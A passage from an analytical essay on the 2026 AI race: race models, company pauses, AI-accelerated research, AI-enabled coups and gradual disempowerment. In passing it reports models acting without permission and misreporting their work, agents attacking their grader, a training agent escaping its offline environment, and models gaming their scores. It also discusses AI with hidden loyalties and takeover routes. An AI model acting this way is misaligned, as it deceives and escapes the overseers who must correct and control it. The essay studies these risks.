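The teams may also know more. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams take the greatest risks, because they need to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e (up to a maximum of 1). A leader with a close rival therefore takes almost no precautions. The formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 1:

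| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the level of enmity and on how much skill matters.

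More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

Of the cases in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, frontier AI in 2026 is closest to the one where every team's capability is public. Developers publish test results, customers compare systems within days, and the best released systems perform almost equally well. In the model, this is dangerous for the leader. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share technology or merge. A merger would also concentrate power, which the model does not include.

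### What the model leaves out

The model has a single finish line and a single winner, but real companies can do well in second place, and customers can punish a careless product. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because it was worse than the previous version at telling users what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman called this a normal product decision. In this case, the safer choice was also in the company's commercial interest. Amodei says recruits have a similar effect, because other companies become more interested in a safety practice when several recruits tell them they chose Anthropic for it.

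Harm can also happen before anyone wins the race. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were part of a test, and a company that was behind could have had the same accident.

The model also leaves out laws and binding agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues note that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium. Each team would need to know that the others were keeping their word, and Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside each company is meant to provide that assurance. Evaluators who report on precautions could make the race safer, even if publishing capabilities makes it more dangerous.

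Agreement between states is harder. The New Indian Express describes a newer model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In it, two players weigh the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and their doubt about whether the prize exists. Depending on these values, both may pause or both may race. Both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the other rushes to catch up.

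The newspaper's columnist argues that Amodei assumes the last of these situations and tries to solve it by denying China chips. In the model, however, the trailing player stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Statements like Bessent's also make agreement less likely, because they portray the winner's advantage as the largest possible.

Verification is another obstacle. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A limit on how fast AI improves itself would have the same problem, since nobody can measure that speed from outside a data centre.

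### Speed and caution in 2026

The July open letter from AI employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), explains that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked for an international effort to build the means to slow AI development, but not for an immediate slowdown. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported it as a call for an immediate one. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, and Meta declined to comment. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary).

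OpenAI acted first. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, it expressed concern about the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. According to ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

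On 12 September, Amodei called for a general slowdown. He believed that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors. He was also alarmed that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had sacrificed themselves for their group and tried to break into the program grading them. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

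Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

Altman agreed the same day that developers needed to control the pace of frontier AI development, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. A day later, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added that companies did not have to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. Amodei had asked for such an exemption because some agreements between competitors could be illegal. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, but Trump rejected it.

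OpenAI's second pause came in late September, after an agent in a training environment that was supposed to be offline reached an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had AI agents attack its own defences and found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In November OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases.

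Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and put new frontier releases on hold until it could detect misuse better. The delay did not follow an incident. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days after training it.

These are real departures from the behaviour in the model, but they are small. Six weeks is at least 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to twelve months. The 14-day wait reduces the lead much less, because Anthropic can keep doing research with its older models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might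 be six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add only twelve weeks.

Not all competitors slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, even though one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had reported early signs of AI improving itself. A company's position in the race may also have affected whether it could wait. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had enough of a lead to hold back its next large model, unless a competitor caught up. In the model, too, a larger lead allows more safety. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading when it announced its delay, so investors did not punish it for waiting.

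The companies made all these decisions themselves. Neither voters nor legislators could order the pauses or stop OpenAI from ending them. Amodei accepts that company promises are not enough and wants Congress to pass a law. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first.

### Who benefits from talk of a race

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that talk of a race with China serves those companies by making regulation look disloyal. If a company's lead counts as the country's lead, anyone who slows the company down appears to be helping an enemy. Legislators then have to defend their patriotism before they can discuss the risks. The headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes a safety proposal in these terms.

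In September 2026, company heads were asking for regulation, and the president was citing the AI race as a reason to refuse. Companies don't control talk of a race, but they benefit from it and use it selectively. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei supports limits on selling chips to China and measures against copying the abilities of American models. These measures may protect national security, but they also protect Anthropic from competitors.

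Calls for caution can also serve companies' interests. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that established developers can afford strict rules that would ruin new ones. It also points out that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A law could partly address these objections by exempting small developers and having a public body choose and pay the evaluators.

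The reply to AI Now is that Chinese competition is real. Chinese models are months behind, and no American law can slow them down. Even Bauschard, who thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. This is a good argument against a long halt by one country, but a weaker one against outside evaluators or published risk assessments, which need not take much time. Any proposed rule can fairly be judged by how much of the lead it would use up and whether the extra safety is worth that.

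### If the rival dropped out

The Manhattan Project continued at the same pace after its leaders knew that Germany had no bomb. China, by contrast, is still competing in AI. Its developers publish models that anyone can test, so American officials have far better evidence about their rival than General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had about Germany, though they could still misjudge China's aims. Nobody could ever rule out a secret Chinese superintelligence programme by the standard of proof that Groves applied to Germany.

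The AI race could also continue even if an agreement with Beijing removed the national reason to hurry. AI companies would still compete with each other and have to justify their spending to investors, much as Byrnes expected to have to justify the bomb's cost to Congress. These commercial pressures would remain until the companies faced common rules.

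## Could an AI company overpower its own government?

No AI company could overpower the US government today. One might be able to in the future if AI sped up AI research so much that a small lead became a huge one, and if the army and police came to depend on that company's models. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, but people still direct the work. One attempt to estimate the risks attributes more of the danger to heads of government than to heads of companies.

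### How a small lead could become a large one

Ajeya Cotra set out the argument in Planned Obsolescence in June 2026. It runs as follows:

1. People will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Auditors may need it to detect fraud that AI commits at great speed, and armies may need it against other countries' AI-run armies.
2. The leading developers are only a few months apart, so for now their models are fairly interchangeable and nobody has to rely on a single company.
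3. When AI can do AI research as well as people can, progress may speed up sharply. A lead of a few months would then contain far more progress than it does now.
4. The leader's AI may become so strong that neither human institutions nor rival models can defend anyone against it. The state would have to rely on the leader's AI even for protection from the leader.

Cotra writes that if the company sold the government an AI it had trained to obey the company's chief executive, double agents would in effect run the government. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a few months' lead would become a vast one, but this depends on how fast AI improves once it matches human researchers.

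A simple calculation shows how a lead in time becomes a lead in ability. If ability doubles every d months, a company that is L months ahead has an advantage of

advantage = 2^(L/d)

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by how long a person would need to do the tasks it can complete. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about these measurements, reports that this length doubled every seven months in METR's original estimate, but about every 3.5 months among models from 2025. The table applies both rates, and a faster hypothetical one, to a three-month lead.

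| Time for task length to double | Growth in one year | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 1.35 times |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 month (hypothetical) | 4,096 times | 8 times |

When the follower's AI can do a ten-hour task, the leader's can do one of 13.5 hours at the slower measured speed and 18 hours at the faster one. Doubling the speed makes a three-month lead worth as much as a six-month lead was before. A lead of this size is useful in business, but it would not let a company defeat an army. Cotra's argument needs much faster progress, about as fast as in the last row or faster.

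It also needs progress to keep accelerating. Suppose the leader moves from the slower measured speed to the faster one, and the follower does the same when it reaches the same level three months later. The leader's advantage grows from 1.35 to 1.8 during those three months and then stops growing.

The calculation is a limited guide to power because METR's tasks involve coding, which developers focus on, and nobody knows how the length of a coding task translates into military strength.

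### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, Anthropic let METR see internal data and results from unreleased models, and interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

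Part of the evidence is Anthropic's own index of scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered this number very uncertain.

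The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But the acceleration could increase as AI takes over more research tasks.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said publishing what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe,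 but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Voters and legislators who want to know whether a company is pulling ahead therefore depend on what it chooses to reveal.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubled progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute one unit a year, and the total doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before.

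Finding better methods takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is

pace = √(work × compute)

If compute for experiments stays the same, researchers have to do four times as much work to double the pace and nine times as much to triple it. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when progress is fast, so Cotra's final guess is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put the figure at about twelve times. This only weakly supports Cotra's guess, because METR gave the polls very little weight.

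Cotra warns that simply extending a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. But under the same formula, the acceleration also gets harder to sustain, because each further doubling of the pace takes four times the work unless the company gets more compute for experiments.

Cotra also concluded that Anthropic had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set out in its own safety policy. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

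### What AI cannot yet do alone

Epoch AI tested whether models could do research without people. It gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their results with a recent method from human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method or had access to the internet.

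On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gains, but it also made training much slower. Adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although both had noted that this would inflate the results. People would therefore have to check all such work, which makes it less useful.

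Newer models did not fully solve the task either, even though they had probably seen the human method in training. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

The findings from METR and Epoch AI are compatible because METR estimated how fast a company improves its models when people direct the AI, while Epoch AI tested AI that had to direct itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same distinction, reporting that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most tests of AI's research ability cover only narrow tasks with results that are easy to check.

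OpenAI's experience is similar. Its *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

There is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, at least at Anthropic, but much less that research will soon run without people and pull one company far ahead. METR studied only one company, so its assessment cannot show whether Anthropic's lead over its rivals is growing.

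### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

A company might not need a huge lead if the state had already handed important work to the company's AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power illegitimately, relying on AI instead of human supporters. The paper identifies three risk factors, assuming AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military strategy and hacking.

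Leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal to them personally. The danger is greatest in the armed forces, where a president might insist that military AI put his or her commands first, despite legal limits. Officials who fear falling behind another country could adopt such systems before proper safeguards exist. Even without an automated army, a leader could use obedient AI in the civil service to watch opponents and censor critics. Strikes would be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' work.

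AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the law while secretly serving one person or group. Foreign governments or officials might try to arrange this, but Davidson and colleagues think the heads of AI projects pose the greatest risk, especially if AI has already replaced most of their employees. One generation of AI could pass a hidden loyalty on to the next. The army might then buy a system that passed its security tests but still served someone else.

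Exclusive access is the third risk factor. If only a few executives or officials could use the strongest AI, they would have better advice, plans and hacking ability than anyone who might oppose them. They could gain power gradually and legally, then stage a coup once they were strong enough.

Personal loyalty is mainly a risk from people who already command an institution, while a company that supplies the institution is more likely to use hidden loyalty. Exclusive access to stronger AI could help either of them, and it also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because outside inspectors would have only weaker AI to help them.

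Coups almost never occur in mature democracies, let alone succeed. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from a careers advice non-profit, accepts this but argues that AI removes one of the main reasons, the need for many helpers. Amazon's managers, for example, have to persuade 1.5 million employees that their work is at least acceptable, but they would not have to persuade an AI workforce they had trained to obey.

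### Why heads of government account for most of the risk

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the forum user nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Routes led by company heads alone account for about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third of the total.

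Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest risks are that a dictatorship overtakes the democracies in AI and that an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company.

A company head acting alone first has to get past a government that can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A president already commands the armed forces and the police, and only has to escape the limits on that command. One of those limits is that soldiers and officials might refuse an unlawful order, and AI that replaced them would weaken it.

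These numbers are judgements and are not based on past cases. The essay by nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model that also relies on gut estimates, and it gives wide ranges. The figures fall once we allow for the chance that the two assumptions behind them are wrong. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions would hold would get about 12 per cent overall and 4 per cent for company heads alone.

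Controlling humanity's future is also a much more extreme outcome than defeating one government. 80,000 Hours notes that a group that seized one institution, even a powerful one, might still be far from making all the important decisions. A company could therefore overpower its own government without being part of the 8 per cent, so the figure does not directly show whether a company could do so. It is mainly useful for comparing routes, and readers can examine the reason behind that comparison for themselves.

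### What stands in a company's way

A government can arrest executives, cut off a data centre's electricity or take over the company. A reader of Cotra's June essay thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Many powerful people would also have reason to resist the company, since they would lose their positions if it succeeded.

This objection is strong if the government notices the danger in time and can act without the company's help. Neither is certain, because officials know little about the models that companies keep to themselves, and an army that already relied on those models could not be sure whose orders they would follow after a seizure. The reader who predicted nationalisation also recognised that it would itself concentrate power.

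Rival companies are another obstacle, as long as their models are good enough to check or replace the leader's. 80,000 Hours adds that a burst of self-improvement might stall and let the others catch up. Cotra replies that being only slightly behind no longer protects against the leader when progress is fast enough. A rival three months behind would go through the same acceleration later, but by then the leader might have secured a lasting advantage. The worked example suggests that this would require far faster progress than METR has measured so far.

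Employees can resign, warn the public or refuse to help. More than a thousand AI workers signed the open letter of July 2026, so some are willing to speak out. They have influence because companies still need them. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and OpenAI describes people as central to its research. But METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. As a company automates more tasks, fewer people have to agree to a plan or would know about it.

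Physical limits slow both research and weapons production. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and a cloud company could cut off a developer that rents from it. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion.

Building weapons also takes factories, materials and tests, however clever the designer is. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could secretly build an army to match the American one. But if a company supplies the AI for weapons the state has already built, whoever controls that AI could use those weapons. The most plausible way for a company to overpower its government therefore depends on which jobs the government gives to AI and whose AI it buys.

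### Proposed remedies

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Other companies and the government would then have the same AI as the leader's own staff, which would prevent a secret lead. But developers sometimes hold a model back for good reasons, such as its unusual ability to break into computer systems. The rule could force a company to choose between selling a dangerous model and not using it even for safety research. Selling only to a limited group of buyers might avoid some of this danger, but someone would have to choose the group.

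Cotra's other remedy is to have models obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly change whom the models obey. This would address hidden loyalties but give less protection against a government that changes the law to suit itself. An outside body would have to check compliance with both remedies. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders deep access, but that the public may learn little from it if the company can remove the evidence.

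A reader suggested the simpler alternative of preventing AI from matching human researchers. This would remove the cause of the runaway lead, but it would require the kind of agreement between competitors that has been hard to reach.

In their Forethought paper, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, inspect their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest AI with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's models run all of them.

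80,000 Hours considers inspections and better internal security fairly practical, but warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Rules for the government's own use of AI are especially vulnerable, because the leaders they restrain may also enforce them. Even then, buying from several suppliers offers some protection, since a leader who wanted to put every system under one person's control would have to win over or replace each supplier.

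## Could democratic control weaken without a seizure of power?

Democratic control could weaken slowly, without a coup, if governments came to need their citizens less. States have long depended on people to fight, work and pay taxes, and AI could eventually do much of the work and generate most of the taxable income. The signs of this are still weak. American workers' share of national income is shrinking, though the reasons are disputed, and the AI industry spends heavily on politics. But in November 2026 voters opposed the industry in almost every local vote on data centres.

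### What citizens gained from mass war

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) compares European rulers to racketeers who sold protection, sometimes from dangers they had created themselves. To get money and men for war, rulers built up a state apparatus and made alliances with particular social classes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes from Tilly's later work the argument that a state that needed a willing army and skilled workers also had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. In 1918, the last year of the First World War, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women over 30.

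The best statistical evidence concerns taxes. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mass mobilisation led people to demand higher taxes on the wealthy, because it seemed fair to conscript the money of the rich if the state conscripted the labour of the poor. Michigan Radio reports that the two political scientists studied two centuries of tax data from 20 countries, and that democracies have rarely taxed the rich very heavily except during a mass war. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of their later book, adds that they found little evidence that the spread of democracy had the same effect.

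Comparisons between countries cannot easily separate the effects of mobilisation from those of everything else that happens in a major war. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) also finds that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Citizens gained a claim on the state by being useful to it, but wealthy opponents could still defeat that claim.

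Without a war, supporters of taxes on the very rich need another argument. In November 2026 Californians voted on a 5 per cent tax on assets above $1 billion, and a co-founder of Google spent more than $100 million opposing it. Two days after the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *From data centers to abortion* that the result was too close to call.

Scheve and Stasavage think the argument from wartime sacrifice has lost its force because modern technology lets states fight with smaller armies, according to a Canadians for Tax Fairness summary of their book. AI could reduce states' need for people much further. The Manhattan Project was secret and hurried, but it needed nearly 130,000 workers, and the wider war needed millions of soldiers. An AI race depends mainly on chips and electricity, so it could bring the secrecy and haste of wartime without giving ordinary people anything to bargain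 with.

### How gradual disempowerment would work

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy and the state as AI replaces people in them. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that people steer large institutions in two ways. The first is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The second requires no effort, because an economy or an army that needs people has to keep them alive, trained and reasonably willing. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

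The weakening would probably begin in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, so companies mostly produce what people want, and people can pay because they earn wages. But a company that had people check every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide. AI workers are also quick to copy, and employers owe them no minimum wage. Students and firms would stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the shift to AI.

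Wages might give little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. People might still live well afterwards on investments or state payments but have little say in what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has always depended on people to pass on ideas and customs, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. This limit would weaken if AI wrote and spread most of what people read, and people relied on it for news, advice and friendship. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means than ever of making and sharing art but little influence in the states around them. Voters who relied on AI for news would judge their government using information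 that AI had chosen for them.

If AI reduced workers' share of income, the state would lose much of its financial reason to look after citizens. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate and workers earn 60 per cent of that income. A policy that halved their earnings would cut revenue by 30 per cent. If AI reduced their share to 10 per cent, with the rest going to the owners of AI and other property, the same policy would cut revenue by only 5 per cent.

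Kulveit and colleagues see a precedent in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Their governments can keep the army and the elite loyal while giving less attention to everyone else. However, oil states usually control the oil, whereas private companies own most frontier AI. A government living on taxes from a few AI companies might have to bargain with them as earlier governments bargained with citizens. If it took over the companies, it would have hardly anyone to bargain with.

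AI could also replace the soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and better surveillance could stop protests before they began. Laws that AI drafted and interpreted might become too complex for legislators to understand without AI's help. Governments would accept these changes partly to save money and partly for fear of falling behind other states, a fear also present in wartime technology races. Elections could continue, but the winners would depend on advice that neither they nor the voters could check.

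Trying to fix one part of the system could damage another. For example, if the state replaced lost wages with a payment to every citizen, it would protect living standards, but citizens would then depend on the state when it no longer depended on them.

### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not stop the process even if they noticed it, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and individuals would keep using AI for its benefits. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. Lack of awareness doesn't seem to be the problem so far. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 election, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110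 Million Midterm Fight*.

Another objection is that earlier machines also replaced workers, who then found new and often better jobs. The reply is that those machines did narrow tasks, while AI might do the new jobs as well. That reply depends on AI being able to manage without people, which the best models could not yet do in Epoch AI's research test.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because these scenarios work only if AI advances faster than the backlash against it. People losing influence would have time to react, and if they blocked data centres or elected legislators hostile to AI early enough, progress might stall before governments could do without them.

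It is also unclear whether political rights depend on economic usefulness. Pensioners have great influence in most democracies even though they do not work. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But workers have a reason to protect pensioners' interests because they expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs its citizens' labour and taxes. These cases show that established democratic institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens' economic contributions, but it is untested whether they would survive if the state needed almost none.

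A commenter on *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing 80,000 Hours' article on power concentration, is optimistic for a different reason. The commenter thinks most people's selfish wants are limited, and so expects anyone with vast wealth to care more about altruism once those wants are met. Even if this is right, citizens who depend on a ruler's generosity have lost democratic control. The post leaves open whether deliberate power grabs or economic forces are the greater danger. The two could combine, since seizing power would be easier in a country where economic forces had already weakened the checks on it.

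### Workers' share of income

Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of the country's income. UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* reports that, on another official measure, workers' share of output in the second quarter was 52.8 per cent, the lowest since those records began in 1947.

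Workers' share reached about 58 per cent in 1970 and then began a long decline. Gradual disempowerment would predict such a decline, but AI cannot have caused most of it. Common Dreams links the decline to weaker unions, globalisation, mergers and tax policy, and quotes the economist Elise Gould, who says workers lack the leverage to bid up their wages. Another economist, Raymond Robertson, partly blames automation.

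AI can also reduce workers' share of income without replacing anyone, because the investment boom raises technology companies' profits. Productivity grew by only 1.4 per cent in the second quarter, more slowly than a year earlier, and we would expect faster growth if AI were already doing much of people's work. Workers who receive half of all income are also still indispensable to the state.

### AI money in the midterm elections

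Much of the AI industry's money in the 2026 midterms went through two opposing networks of super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

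Published totals differ because they cover different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) adds up donations, while Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) gives spending on party primaries. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) cites a count for seats in Congress, and NDTV Profit has the latest totals for each network.

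| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to groups linked to the AI industry | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| Both networks' spending on primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Stan |
| All spending by Public First, by its own count | Over $63 million | NDTV Profit |
| All spending by Leading the Future | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit |

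The two networks together spent at least $117 million, based on the latest figures. That total excludes Meta, which had announced plans to spend $65 million on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It also excludes Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election. Musk runs a frontier developer but has many other political interests.

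The money had mixed results. In a Democratic primary for Congress, Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI employees then objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

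The largest general-election expenditure, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, also failed to win the seat. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many were in safe seats, so their success is weak evidence of its influence.

Donors may find it easier to block laws than to win elections. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so its opponents need only 41 senators to block it. But Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money.

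### Dependence on a few suppliers

A government can also lose control by relying on services it cannot easily replace. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than two-thirds of the cloud computing market, according to The Nation (2025). AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that AI strengthens their position because developers need more and more computing power. These findings cover the whole market, so they do not show how much public bodies depend on these companies. The Pentagon's complaint in March 2026 about relying on one AI provider is more direct evidence, but it concerns a single department.

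### The votes on data centres

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that voters chose to limit or oppose data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. They passed 27 restrictive measures, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 measures that favoured development. In Grove City, Ohio, a project now needs voters' approval if it covers over 50 acres or exceeds set limits on electricity and water use. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

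Nine of the 40 results were not legally binding, and just over half of all the measures were in Ohio, so the results don't represent a national decision. But the binding votes gave residents real power over a very wealthy industry. Residents decided before construction and can vote again if they change their minds, although the company can still build somewhere else.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI has replaced most workers, so votes in 2026 cannot refute their argument. But the towns' power came from land and law, so a fall in residents' wages would not by itself remove it. The towns would lose that power if a state legislature or Congress took the decision away from them.

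Voters also rejected some of the industry's allies in larger contests. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe how Democrats used unease about data centres to win the governorship of Texas and a Senate seat in Ohio. Musk had spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. But Democrats did well across the country, so AI may explain only a small part of these results.

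### How voters curbed the railroads

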